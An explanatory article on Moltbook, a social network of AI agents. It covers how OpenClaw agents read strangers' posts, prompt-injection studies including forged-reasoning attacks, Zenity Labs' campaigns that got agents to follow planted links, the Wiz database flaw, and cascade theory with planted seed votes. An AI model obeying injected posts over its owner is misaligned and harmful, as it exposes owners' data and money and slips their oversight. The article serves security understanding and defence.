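# Information cascades and injected instructions in social networks of AI agents

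## What a social network of AI agents is

A social network of AI agents is a website where computer programs, rather than people, write the posts, comment on them and vote. The largest is Moltbook, a discussion forum that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched on 28 January 2026. It works similarly to Reddit, where people submit posts to topic communities and vote them up or down. Anyone can read Moltbook, but under its rules only agents may post and vote. Many of those agents also have access to something outside the site, such as an email account or a cryptocurrency wallet, so a post there can have effects beyond the forum.

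### Agents, permissions and prompt injection

An agent is a program built on a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) that reads material, decides what to do and acts through tools, often without a person checking each step. The model only produces text. When that text is a request to open a file, run a command or send a message, the surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next step. What an agent can do depends on the permissions its owner has granted. An agent that can only read a calendar might leak an appointment, while one with a command line can do most of what its owner could do at the same keyboard.

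Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, free software that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. He renamed it several times, using names including Clawdbot and Moltbot, before settling on OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. It runs on the owner's computer, sends prompts to an outside model such as Claude or DeepSeek, and receives instructions through a chat app such as Signal or Telegram. People use it for many kinds of tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* describes an agent whose Indonesian-speaking owner has it remind his family to pray five times a day. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a post in which another agent reports that it can now control its owner's Android phone remotely.

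Owners shape an agent through plain text files. One file, SOUL.md, describes the agent's character, and another holds its memory between sessions. A third lists what to do at each heartbeat, a scheduled check-in when the agent visits the platform and acts.

Prompt injection is text placed where a model will read it, written so that the model treats it as an instruction. Suppose an owner asks an agent to summarise the comments under a bread recipe, and one commenter has told any AI assistant reading the page to end with a line praising rye. That command is the injected instruction, and the injection has worked if the summary praises rye. Injection can work because the owner's request and the stranger's comment both reach the model as text, and nothing in the text reliably marks whose instructions the model should follow.

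The mechanism behind the harmless praise of rye also works on an agent that can read private mail. Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, reports Willison's warning about a "lethal trifecta", in which an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. A hostile text can get such an agent to fetch a secret and send it out. Every agent that joins Moltbook meets the last two conditions, because it reads strangers' posts and can send data out by posting. Whether it also has access to private data depends on its owner.

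### Moltbook from launch to sale

Schlicht built the site with his own OpenClaw agent, which he named Clawd Clawderberg after Meta's chief executive, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*. He later said he had not written any of the code himself. To add an agent, an owner configures it and claims it with a public post on X. The agent then uses the site by sending commands to its programming interface instead of clicking as a person would.

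An agent on Moltbook can post in a topic community, called a submolt, or comment on another agent's post. Other agents vote posts up or down. These votes count toward an account's karma, a running total that serves as its reputation. They also help determine the order of the feed, the list of posts the platform returns when an agent requests something to read. The feed is important because agents seldom seek each other out. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) classified 67,836 first contacts between pairs of agents and found that 85.9% began with a comment on a post that still had fewer than ten upvotes. Mentions by name accounted for 0.8%.

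Moltbook grew abruptly around its official launch on 28 January. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, counted one post the day before the launch, 44 on the day itself and about 7,400 on 30 January. Half of the posts that received comments got the first one within 24 seconds, but 93.5% of comments never received a reply, and 34.1% of all messages were exact copies of other messages.

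On 31 January 404 Media reported that a misconfigured database let anyone take control of any agent on the site and post as it. Moltbook went offline, fixed the flaw and reset every agent's key. In February it added a test meant to keep humans out. On 10 March Meta announced that it was buying the platform for an undisclosed price. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reported that Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr would join Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research unit. The Decoder quotes an internal post in which Meta's Vishal Shah said the attraction was a registry where agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". OpenAI had hired Steinberger a few weeks earlier.

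The site's size depends heavily on what one counts. Five days after Schlicht began work, the site claimed 1.5 million agents, though the security firm Wiz found only about 17,000 owners behind them. By 6 June 2026 it listed 2,895,874 registered agents, of which 206,839 were "human-verified". That label seems to mean that a person has claimed the agent, but it does not show who writes the agent's posts.

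Counts of agents that have posted or commented are far lower. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) provides the newest count, from a dataset of 4,189,979 posts and 19,617,496 comments by 184,909 active agents up to 6 October 2026. Most of those agents are no longer active. Weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch and then fell more than tenfold, and only a few tens of new ones now appear each day. The site still receives roughly 10,000 posts a day. Moltbook in late 2026 is therefore much smaller and steadier than when it made headlines, which is the period most of the early studies describe.

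### How much of the activity people direct

In its first week, Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion about crustaceans and wrote manifestos against humanity. Almost immediately, people questioned whether agents had written the posts.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as human direction. A person can write a post and send it under an agent's name, tell an agent to post about religion now, or write an agent's character file once and never look at it again. All three happen on Moltbook, and they look alike from the outside.

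Impersonation was easy. Gal Nagli of Wiz, who got into the database, told Fortune (2026) that there was no way to verify whether a given post came from an agent or a person posing as one. A later test meant to screen out humans sets a garbled arithmetic puzzle with a short time limit, which a language model can solve faster than a person can read it. But a person can pass the puzzle to a chatbot. The test also seems to reject AI agents sometimes. *Autoreflection* (2026) follows one prominent account, eudaemon_0, that produced 6,224 comments in eleven days, 19% of them less than a second after the one before. Moltbook briefly suspended it for failing to prove that it was an AI.

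Li tried to measure human involvement from the timing of posts alone. An agent left alone wakes on a schedule, so its posts should come at fairly even intervals, while a person prompting it would disrupt the pattern. For each account, Li computed the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. Li took values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and values above 1.0 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest fell in between. Another 46,094 accounts, 82% of the total, had too few posts to classify.

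These percentages are less reliable than they look, because an agent that wakes up regularly may not post regularly. It decides at each check-in whether to write anything. If it posts with probability *p* each time, independently of earlier check-ins, the coefficient of variation is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts on one check-in in ten therefore scores about 0.95 without any human involvement, and it would have to post on more than three in four to score below 0.5. Any drift in its habits over the fortnight raises the score further. The opposite error is also possible, since a simple script on a timer, with no language model, would be classed as autonomous.

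Li had no accounts known to be autonomous or human-run to check against, so relied on the February outage. Every agent needed a new key afterwards, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, against 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation that human-run agents came back first. That is hard to reconcile with another part of the paper, which reports that the share of autonomous accounts jumped to 47.9% in the days after the restart and explains this by scheduled agents resuming before human-run ones.

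Li's work on where the famous themes came from is more useful. He looked for the first appearance of six of them and found none that began with a clearly autonomous account. That result depends partly on the same timing scores, but the evidence for one theme, agents' habit of writing about "my human", does not. The wording was in the instruction file that Moltbook gave to agents, which suggested that they share something they had helped their human with that day. Many observers had thought the agents developed the habit themselves.

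De Marzo and colleagues partly disagree. They accept that nobody can fully verify autonomy on the site, but argue that the volume of activity makes it implausible that people control each interaction. This is a good argument against people typing the posts and comments themselves, but a weaker one against people running scripts. Spam bots had flooded 33,578 of the posts they collected, and they had to discard these posts, which held about half of all the comments they had stored.

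Owners describe something in between. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, interviewed 11 of them and surveyed another 53. Fifty of the 53 had changed their agent's setup, and about two thirds made changes at least weekly. The interviewees mostly steered their agents through instructions, reading material and constraints, and seldom directed individual posts. One had talked with his agent at length about books that mattered to him, which he called giving it "a library card". Another had started his agent on food affordability, then broadened its brief to finance when its replies grew repetitive. These are keen owners of long-running agents, and only 18.6% of those invited to the survey gave a usable response, so the findings probably don't apply to accounts registered in bulk and abandoned.

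The evidence suggests that people set the character and topics of most agents, models write most of the non-spam text, and people were directly involved in much of what went viral. Nobody has reliable figures for these proportions.

Uncertainty about whether a person or a model is acting affects some findings about Moltbook more than others. It matters little for who wrote a hostile post, because a prompt injection typed by a person works on a reading agent just as well as one composed by a model. *When Agents Talk* (2026) adds that a harmful post need not reflect the agent's own intent, since an owner can write the harm into its configuration files. The uncertainty matters more for findings about how agents respond to posts. A thousand upvotes might come from a thousand models that each evaluated the post, or from one person running a script. An agent that appears to obey a post may be following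 an earlier order from its owner. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) therefore limits its conclusions to text that looks agent-like and makes no claim about who produced it, and the same limit applies to other studies of the site. Laboratory experiments avoid the problem because the researchers know that every participant is a model, but they lack the scale and mixed motives of the real site.

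### From a post to an action

A Moltbook post goes through several steps before it changes anything outside the platform. Someone writes it, and the platform ranks it in the feed. Agents fetch the feed and read what is near the top. Some of them vote, which changes the ranking for later readers. If the post contains an instruction, each agent that reads it either carries it out or ignores it. An agent that carries it out may also copy the text into a new post or message, which then goes through the same steps with new readers. The post can fail at any step, and a platform's designers can intervene at most of them.

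Two things can spread along this path, and the first is a judgement about what is good. In an information cascade, each chooser follows earlier choices and sets aside its own evidence, so a mediocre post can collect hundreds of votes because it already had ten. This damages the site's ranking, which no longer carries much information about quality, but it need not change anything outside the site. A cascade depends on agents seeing what others chose, or at least being affected by it.

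The other is an action. A post with no votes can still empty a wallet if one agent with the right permissions reads the instruction injected in it and complies. For the instruction to spread further, some of the agents that obey it must also pass it on. Hiding vote counts might well weaken a cascade without affecting injected instructions. Removing an agent's access to money would limit the theft but would not make its votes more independent.

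Information cascades and injected instructions can still reinforce each other. A cascade moves a post higher in the feed, where more agents will read it and any instruction it contains. If the instruction is to upvote the post, every agent that obeys pushes it further up.

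## How a post becomes an instruction

The OpenClaw software starts each of an agent's visits to Moltbook on a timer, so the agent reads strangers' posts without its owner asking it to. The model receives these posts in the same text as the owner's instructions. A post becomes an instruction if the model treats part of it as something to do.

### One heartbeat, step by step

The timer belongs to the gateway, a program on the owner's computer that passes messages between the owner, the model and the agent's tools. One heartbeat on Moltbook goes roughly as follows:

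1. The timer fires, by default every 30 minutes, or every hour for some owners who use Claude. The gateway sends the model a standing prompt to read the owner's checklist and "follow it strictly". According to the documentation from OpenClaw, this prompt goes in as a user message, so it has the same authority as something the owner has just typed.
2. The agent reads the checklist, a text file on the owner's computer. If the agent has joined Moltbook, the checklist includes a line about fetching an instruction file from moltbook.com and following it. The owner need not have written that line. As Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues explain in *Form Without Function* (2026), Moltbook's joining instructions ask the agent to add it.
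3. The agent downloads the instruction file. The security firm Zenity examined one version for Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*. It suggested checking private messages at every heartbeat, looking at the feed every few hours and posting when the agent had something to share. It also gave the exact commands for reading the site.
4. The agent requests posts. One of the commands returns the 15 newest from the communities and accounts that the agent follows.
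5. The model chooses what to do. It can vote, comment, write a post, open a link, use any other tool it has, or stop. After each action it chooses again.
6. The model writes a closing reply. If nothing needs the owner's attention, this is a short all-clear code, which the software discards. Even a longer reply does not reach the owner's chat app unless the owner has changed the default setting.

By the fifth step, the model's context (all the text it works from when choosing what to do) holds the owner's checklist, Moltbook's instruction file and a batch of posts by strangers. It usually also holds the agent's recent conversation with its owner, because heartbeats run in the main session by default. If the owner discussed a medical bill with the agent in the morning, the bill may still be in the context when the agent reads Moltbook at noon. OpenClaw offers a setting that starts each heartbeat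 with a blank history, though its documentation recommends this mainly for saving money.

Agents now go through this loop often. At launch, the joining instructions set the check-in interval at four hours or more. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, it changed to 30 minutes on 5 February 2026. An agent that fetched the 15 newest posts at every half-hourly check-in would read up to 720 posts a day. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers scheduled their own agents to run every 20 minutes and got about 400 sessions from each in a week.

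### Why models take posts for orders

A model needs some way to tell its owner's request from a stranger's. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) reports that early models were trained to follow instructions but not to choose between conflicting ones. Developers now train models on an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the software's developer above the user and the user above anything a tool returns. Markers around each piece of text show whether it came from the developer, the user or a tool. A Moltbook post arrives through a tool, so the model should use it as information and never follow instructions in it.

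In practice, models seem to judge where a text came from largely by how it sounds. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested this by examining models' internal activity. They placed each of many passages of ordinary web text inside five different sets of markers, including those for a user message, a tool result and the model's own reasoning. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes this activity as input, to tell which markers surrounded a passage. Because the same passages appeared in every set of markers, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

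The probe nevertheless responded to style. In a short conversation about gardening, it gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The researchers then removed the original markers and wrapped the whole conversation in markers for user text. The probability stayed at 85%, and the same passages got only a 2% probability of being user text. The model internally represented text that sounded like reasoning in nearly the same way as text labeled as reasoning, and when style and label conflicted, the representation followed the style.

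In another test, the researchers asked agents with command-line access to summarise a web page that hid a command to upload a file of secrets. When the command was disguised as a message from the user, most models followed it in 0–2% of attempts, though gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, followed it in 26%. When the page also contained forged reasoning in the model's own style, the success rate rose to 56–70%. In a related test, rewording such forgeries to keep the argument but remove the style cut their success rate from 61% to 10%.

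Ye and colleagues also used the probe to predict which attacks would work. Across 1,000 attempts to extract data from agents, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the least measured confusion about the source to 70% in the group with the most. This is only a correlation, but the rewording test supports a causal link. The models they attacked date from 2025, and newer ones may distinguish sources better, but *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, from October 2026, treats the weakness as current.

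Moltbook makes the hierarchy harder to apply because the platform's instruction file is also tool output, and the owner's checklist includes following it. An agent therefore can't simply refuse to obey anything it downloads. It has to follow the instruction file but distrust the posts it downloads from the same website a moment later. The file also encourages the agent to engage with posts, so opening a link that a post recommends may count as part of its job.

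### How well current models resist

The compliance rate is the share of agents that carry out an injected instruction after reading it. It is one of the main quantities in any estimate of how far an instruction will spread, because even a widely read post has no effect if no agent obeys it. The rate varies with the model, the wording of the post, the action requested and how many times the agent sees the post.

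Attempts to make the best models take harmful actions rarely succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families, which suggests a shared weakness more than separate bugs.

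These competitions set a demanding standard for success. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, has repeatedly held one, most recently in August 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the harms that participants try to cause, including theft of private data, destruction of data and unintended payments. Participants also try hard to win, so their attempts are probably better than the average hostile post.

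A low success rate per attempt can still mean a high risk for an agent that reads all day, because it may meet many attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a separate Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. Attackers got through to Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with a hundred.

If each attempt had an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 4.7%, that gives about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured figures are lower, especially at a hundred attempts, so failures seem to cluster, probably because some combinations of task and attack fail however often the attacker repeats them. Multiplying a laboratory rate by the number of posts an agent reads will therefore give too high a forecast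 for Moltbook.

The setting can matter more than the number of attempts. VentureBeat compares results from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the agent worked through a graphical interface and could reason at length, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time without the extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. A Moltbook agent fits neither case exactly, because it reads plain text through a programming interface but may have many more tools than a restricted coding agent.

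All these figures are for leading models from 2025 and early 2026. Newer models may do better, but we can infer little from the figures about agents whose owners have chosen cheaper models. OpenClaw's documentation suggests cutting costs by using a cheaper model for heartbeats, and its example is a version of Llama with one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. An owner who takes that advice has the agent's weakest model read strangers' posts.

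### What happened when Zenity Labs tried it

Attackers were trying to hijack agents on Moltbook within days of its launch. Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes an account that attracted readers with an emotional story about an abusive owner. Its other posts contained commands to transfer cryptocurrency, labelled to look like official instructions. Some agents recognised the attack and warned others in the comments. Zenity had not verified whether any agent obeyed.

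Zenity then ran its own campaign to test whether posts could get agents to act, using a harmless request. Each post linked to a page that the firm controlled, which recorded who visited. The first post, written by hand, resembled an ordinary prompt injection and received five upvotes, several comments and a few visits. A reworded version received no votes or comments. With so few readers, Zenity couldn't tell whether the wording had made the difference or the first post had appeared when more agents were checking in.

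So Zenity moved the test into a laboratory. Its researchers saved copies of Moltbook's list of newest posts, replaced one post in each with a test post, and served the altered lists to their own agents. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, which Zenity believed were popular among OpenClaw users. For each test post, the researchers recorded whether an agent ignored it, upvoted it, commented on it or followed its link.

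The agents largely ignored simple prompt injections. They skipped posts that looked like spam or pushed hard for engagement, and sometimes downvoted them. Non-English posts also did much worse. The posts that worked told a story, such as an account of investigating a network of agents, and often ended with an open question. Posts about agents' own settings, skills and heartbeats also did well. Zenity attributes this to such terms already appearing in an agent's context, which is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate that cause.

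Zenity reports these results qualitatively, without the number of runs or a rate for each model, so the experiment gives a rough ranking of kinds of post but no compliance rate. It would take more tests to show that the ranking holds for other models or for requests that an agent has reason to refuse.

Still, the result is consistent with the work of Ye and colleagues, who distinguish a model that identifies a text as coming from a web page, and so ignores any command in it, from one that only recognises a familiar attack. A crude injection resembles the examples that developers train models to refuse, while a story about agent networks resembles ordinary posts on Moltbook. The story persuades the agent without posing as a command from its owner or the system, which makes it social engineering more than prompt injection in the strict sense. It may work even when the agent correctly identifies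 the post as a stranger's, because the agent can still follow the link if it seems relevant to its task. A filter that searches posts for hidden commands would miss such a post.

Zenity returned to the live site with the story format, posting about a supposed project to improve coordination between agents. Old posts had been stuck at the top of the main ranked feed for weeks, so Zenity relied on the list of newest posts. It used several accounts to get around posting limits and to upvote its own posts. One post had 35 upvotes, 14 of them from Zenity's accounts, and 19 comments from others. A few other agents republished variations of the posts.

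In less than a week, the page received more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 IP addresses in more than 70 countries. The United States had the most addresses, with 468, followed by Germany with 72. Zenity counts each address as an agent that fetched a post, processed it and chose to follow the link.

The number of IP addresses is only a rough measure of the number of agents. An IP address identifies a connection to the internet, so one agent can be counted several times if its provider changes the address or its requests pass through different proxies. But several agents on one owner's computer would share an address and be counted once. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* found an average of 88 registered agents for each owner in early 2026. Some visitors may not have been agents, since people could click the link and automated crawlers follow links without a language model. Zenity says that it recorded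 only requests from agents but does not explain how it told them apart from other visitors. In its conclusion, Zenity refers to "hundreds" of active agents, a more cautious figure than the thousand in its headline.

Even a few hundred agents would be enough to show that a post on Moltbook can cause agents around the world to contact a server chosen by the poster. The lab test makes this more credible because Zenity knew that the visitors in that test were agents.

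The campaign doesn't give a compliance rate, however, because nobody knows how many agents read the posts. Zenity estimates in one place that a new post stayed among the newest 15 for less than a minute, and in another that it stayed visible for five to ten minutes. If agents check in every half hour at scattered times, a post that stays visible for ten minutes reaches about a third of those that look at the list, and one that stays for a minute reaches about one in thirty. Zenity published many posts but does not say how many. A thousand visitors would mean a compliance rate of 20% if 5,000 agents saw at least one post, but only 2% if 50,000 did.

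The requested action matters just as much. Agents routinely open links as part of their work, but developers train models to refuse to send out passwords. Zenity rightly warns that a malicious actor could have put far more harmful instructions in the same posts. However, the campaign did not test whether the thousand agents involved would have carried them out, and the competition results suggest that capable models usually would not on a given attempt.

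Still, visiting a link carries some risk, because it reveals the agent's address and brings the linked page's text into the agent's context. Moltbook can filter its own posts but doesn't control that page, and the page's owner can change it after the post has passed any check. Following a link can therefore be the first step in an attack. Zenity didn't test whether agents would then obey a harmful page, so the share that would have obeyed is unknown.

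### The platform's own channel

Zenity had to compete for a few minutes of attention in a crowded feed, but whoever controls Moltbook's instruction file does not. Agents that keep the standard setup download the file at each Moltbook check-in, whatever is in the feed, because their owners' checklists include an instruction to follow it.

Two days after the launch, Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, pointed out the risk in the "fetch and follow instructions from the internet every four hours" mechanism. He said users had better hope that the site's owner never turned on them and that nobody broke into the site. The joining instructions saved a copy of the file on the user's computer, which might have offered some protection, but the line in the checklist made the agent fetch a fresh version from the website each time.

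Later security scans flagged the same risk. On 13 February, Socket (2026), which audits software packages, failed Moltbook's package of agent instructions. It found no malicious code, but warned that anyone who could change the remote files might cause agents to take unauthorised actions. A scan on *Molt Skills*, a page in ClawHub's public registry of OpenClaw add-ons, flagged the routine because agents could keep acting in public "without the user reviewing each action".

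A new line in the instruction file doesn't need votes to reach agents. Suppose 10,000 agents check in regularly. The number that act on a text is the number of agents times the share that read it times the share of readers that comply. If a post reaches 20% of the agents and 2% of those comply, 40 agents act on it. A new line in the instruction file reaches nearly all 10,000 within one check-in interval, so even if only half of them follow it, about 5,000 agents act on it. These numbers are invented, but the difference in reach comes from the design.

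Agents should also comply with the file more often than with a post, since their owners asked them to follow it. Moltbook has changed the file several times, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found large shifts in agents' behaviour after some of those changes, which were ordinary edits to posting rules and routines. A capable model might well refuse a new line that told it to send away private keys. Zenity's experiments altered only posts, so they don't measure how often models would refuse such a line.

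Moltbook's early security was poor. It stored its data with Supabase, a database hosting service, and the website's public code contained a key to that database. Such a key is safe to publish if the database has rules about which records each visitor may read or change, but Moltbook's had no such rules. Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read the secret keys of all 1.5 million registered agents, along with 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. In some of those conversations, agents had shared keys to other services, including OpenAI's.

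An outsider with an agent's Moltbook key could post, vote and send messages as that agent. This would have let them speak through accounts that other agents already followed, including those with the most karma. The key worked only on the platform, so it would not by itself have given them control of the owner's computer. The security researcher Jameson O'Reilly found the flaw independently of Wiz, and 404 Media reported his discovery. Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents* adds that 404 Media checked for itself that the keys were accessible.

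The database also let outsiders change existing posts, which in some ways was more dangerous. A person with that access could have replaced the text of a post at the top of the feed with an injected instruction. The post would have kept its votes and its place, and agents would have read the new text at their next check-in. Wiz confirmed the access by changing a live post to a harmless test notice.

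Wiz first contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January. Less than two hours later, Moltbook's first fix blocked access to the agents' keys, but at 00:31 on 1 February Wiz found that it could still edit posts. Moltbook blocked that within 13 minutes and closed the last gaps at 01:00. Wiz says the flaw calls into question the integrity of posts, votes and karma from before the fix, but its report does not establish whether anyone else had used the flaw.

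Wiz does not report being able to change the instruction file itself, which would probably have required control of the website or the cooperation of someone who ran it. The exposed database made possible an attack similar to the one Willison feared. An attacker could have put text into posts and accounts that agents already read, rather than into the agents' standing instructions.

Owners can keep their agents on Moltbook without having them take instructions from the platform's file. The agents in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* instead followed a seven-step checklist that the researchers had written, which began with checking notifications and replies to comments. An agent set up this way still reads strangers' posts and can still be manipulated by them, but changes to Moltbook's file no longer change its instructions.

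## The theory of information cascades

A post's votes help decide how many agents read it, so an author with something to gain wants more votes than the post deserves. A bad post can get those votes even when every voter is honest and sensible, because anyone who sees how others chose has a reason to follow them. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of patients who turn down a good kidney because earlier patients in the queue refused it. Each refusal looks like evidence against the kidney, though most of those patients may only have followed earlier refusals.

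Economists developed the theory independently in two papers. The model below comes from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) reaches much the same result from a different set-up.

### Why two matching votes can settle the rest

Suppose a post is equally likely to be good or bad, and agents vote on it in turn, each trying to vote up if it is good and down if it is bad. Each agent has a private signal, which is its own impression from reading the post. The signal is right with probability *p*, which is more than one half, and is independent of the other agents' signals. An agent sees every earlier vote but none of the signals behind them. If the evidence balances exactly, it tosses a coin.

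The odds that the post is good start at 1 to 1. A favourable signal multiplies the odds by *p*/(1 − *p*), and an unfavourable one divides them by the same factor. With *p* = 0.7, that factor is 7/3, or about 2.33.

The first voter has only its own signal, so it follows that signal, and its vote reveals what the signal was. If it votes up, the second voter starts from odds of 2.33 to 1. If the second voter's own signal is favourable, it also votes up. If not, the two signals cancel, the odds return to 1 to 1, and it tosses a coin.

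The third voter sees two upvotes. The second is weaker evidence than the first because it may have come from a coin toss. An upvote follows an upvote with probability (1 + *p*)/2, or 0.85, if the post is good, and 1 − *p*/2, or 0.65, if it is bad. The second upvote therefore multiplies the odds that the post is good by 0.85/0.65, about 1.31, which brings them to 3.05 to 1. An unfavourable signal would reduce the odds to 1.31 to 1. The post would still be more likely good than bad, so the third voter votes up whatever its own signal.

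An information cascade has now begun. The fourth voter can work out that the third would have voted up in any case, so it learns nothing from the third vote. It faces the same odds as the third voter did, 3.05 to 1, and makes the same choice. Every later voter does the same, because even a thousand more upvotes would leave the odds unchanged.

Two downvotes start a cascade in the other direction by the same reasoning. If the first two votes differ, they cancel out, and the third voter is in the same position as the first. More generally, a cascade starts as soon as one side leads by two votes.

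### How often the crowd gets it wrong

Take a good post and *p* = 0.7. The first two votes can go as follows:

| First two votes | Calculation | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both up | 0.7 × 0.85 | 0.595 | Correct cascade |
| Both down | 0.3 × 0.65 | 0.195 | Wrong cascade |
| One of each | 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.21 | No cascade yet |

For a bad post the numbers are the same, with up and down exchanged.

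If no cascade has begun, the process starts again with the next two voters. The chance that none has begun after ten votes is 0.21⁵, or about 0.04%. In the long run, the share of cascades that are wrong is therefore 0.195/(0.195 + 0.595), or 24.7%. The general formula for the probability of a correct cascade is *p*(*p* + 1)/[2(1 − *p* + *p*²)], which gives 75.3% here.

A voter that ignored everyone else would be right 70% of the time, so considering other votes adds only about five percentage points. Yet together the voters have enough information to be almost certain. If a hundred of them revealed their signals, the majority would be wrong about once in 100,000 cases. But once a cascade begins, new votes no longer reveal the voters' signals.

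Banerjee illustrates the same loss with two restaurants. A hundred people choose in turn between restaurants A and B, and the prior probability that A is better is 51%. Ninety-nine of them have private signals in favour of B, but the one whose signal favours A chooses first and picks A. The second person's signal cancels out the first person's choice, so the second person also picks A because of its higher prior probability. Everyone else then picks A for the same reason.

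The second person acts sensibly but leaves the people after her worse off. Had she followed her own signal, the third person would have learned that it favoured B, and he and everyone after him would have chosen B. Banerjee calls this harm to later choosers the "herd externality". People who didn't yet know their place in the queue might therefore all agree to hide the first few choices from one another. With *p* = 0.7, for instance, a majority of eleven voters who couldn't see each other's votes would be wrong about 8% of the time. The drawback is that each of those eleven has to decide without learning from the others.

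### When some of the votes are planted

Seed votes are early votes that an author casts from its own accounts to make a post look popular. Suppose an attacker publishes a bad post and casts the first two upvotes without anyone suspecting. The third voter reasons as before and votes up, so a wrong cascade begins every time, compared with about 25% of the time when all voters are honest.

Even one seed vote raises the chance of a wrong cascade from 25% to about 74%. The second voter votes the same way with probability 0.65, which starts a wrong cascade. Otherwise the two votes cancel and the honest process starts over, with its 25% chance of going wrong.

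*Observational Learning with Fake Agents* (Poojary and Berry, 2020) models a vote in which each voter is fake with probability ε and fakes always vote up. Honest voters know ε but not which of the others are fake. An upvote may come from a fake, so it multiplies the odds by only (*p* + (1 − *p*)ε)/(1 − *p* + *p*ε). A downvote keeps its full weight because only honest voters cast it.

With *p* = 0.7, two upvotes in a row are still enough to start a cascade as long as ε is below about 31%. Above that it takes three, and above about 48% it takes four. Suspicion on this scale is reasonable, since Zenity's own accounts cast 14 of the 35 upvotes on one of its Moltbook posts.

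More fakes don't always help the attacker. In Poojary and Berry's model, honest voters follow their own signal when the evidence is balanced, instead of tossing a coin. This lowers the chance of a wrong cascade to 15.5% when there are no fakes. When voters suspect a very small share of fakes, the chance that a bad post wins an upvote cascade falls to 13.8%, because a downvote then counts for slightly more than an upvote. After one of each, the balance leans a little towards "bad", and one more downvote can start a cascade against the post.

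As the share of fakes grows, their extra upvotes begin to outweigh this effect. By the paper's formulas, the chance of a wrong upvote cascade reaches about 37% when the share of fakes is just below the 31% threshold. It then drops abruptly to about 21%, because voters start to wait for a third upvote. The chance never rises above about 37%, however many fakes there are.

That ceiling offers limited reassurance because the model scatters fake voters at random among the honest ones, while a real attacker can put its accounts at the front of the queue, where they have the most influence. If later voters suspect that fewer than 31% of votes are fake, two seed votes at the front are still certain to start a cascade. Suspicion also hurts honest authors, since even a very small suspected share of fake votes lowers a good post's chance of winning an upvote cascade from 84% to 75%.

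A rival might also plant fake agents that always downvote. Han (2024), in *Markovian Analysis of Information Cascades with Fake Agents*, adds such agents and finds that at *p* = 0.7 a larger share of them generally makes wrong upvote cascades rarer. His plots cover only bad products, for which a downvote is correct, so they don't show the harm to good ones.

### What breaks a cascade

Cascades form easily but are fragile. In the worked example, the public evidence stays at 3.05 to 1 no matter how many voters join, so any stronger evidence on the other side should change a voter's mind.

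One source of such evidence is a voter with a better private signal. If its signal is right more than 75.3% of the time, the voter should follow it against the crowd. Others can learn from that vote even if they don't know how accurate the voter's signal is, because a vote against a clear lead suggests a strong reason.

A well-informed voter helps the group less if it goes first than if it goes later. Suppose everyone knows that the first voter's signal is slightly better than theirs. The second voter then defers to the first, and so does everyone else. The crowd relies on one signal and is right about 70% of the time instead of 75%. The 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues notes that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior, which reduces this risk.

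New public evidence can also end a cascade, even if it is weaker than a single voter's private signal. After two upvotes, an unfavourable public report that is right just over 57% of the time lowers the odds enough that a voter with an unfavourable private signal will vote down. Votes then depend on private signals once more, so the crowd has another chance to reach the right answer, though it may settle on the wrong one again.

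Repeated public reports make a correct cascade more likely. Bikhchandani and colleagues (1992) calculated that, when *p* is 0.75, the chance of a correct cascade by the thousandth chooser is 81% without public reports. It rises to 86% with an average of one report per thousand choosers, and to 98% with ten. But a weak report before anyone has chosen can do harm, because it may lead early choosers to set aside their own signals. The warnings that some Moltbook agents left under attack posts could work as public evidence, provided later voters read and trust them.

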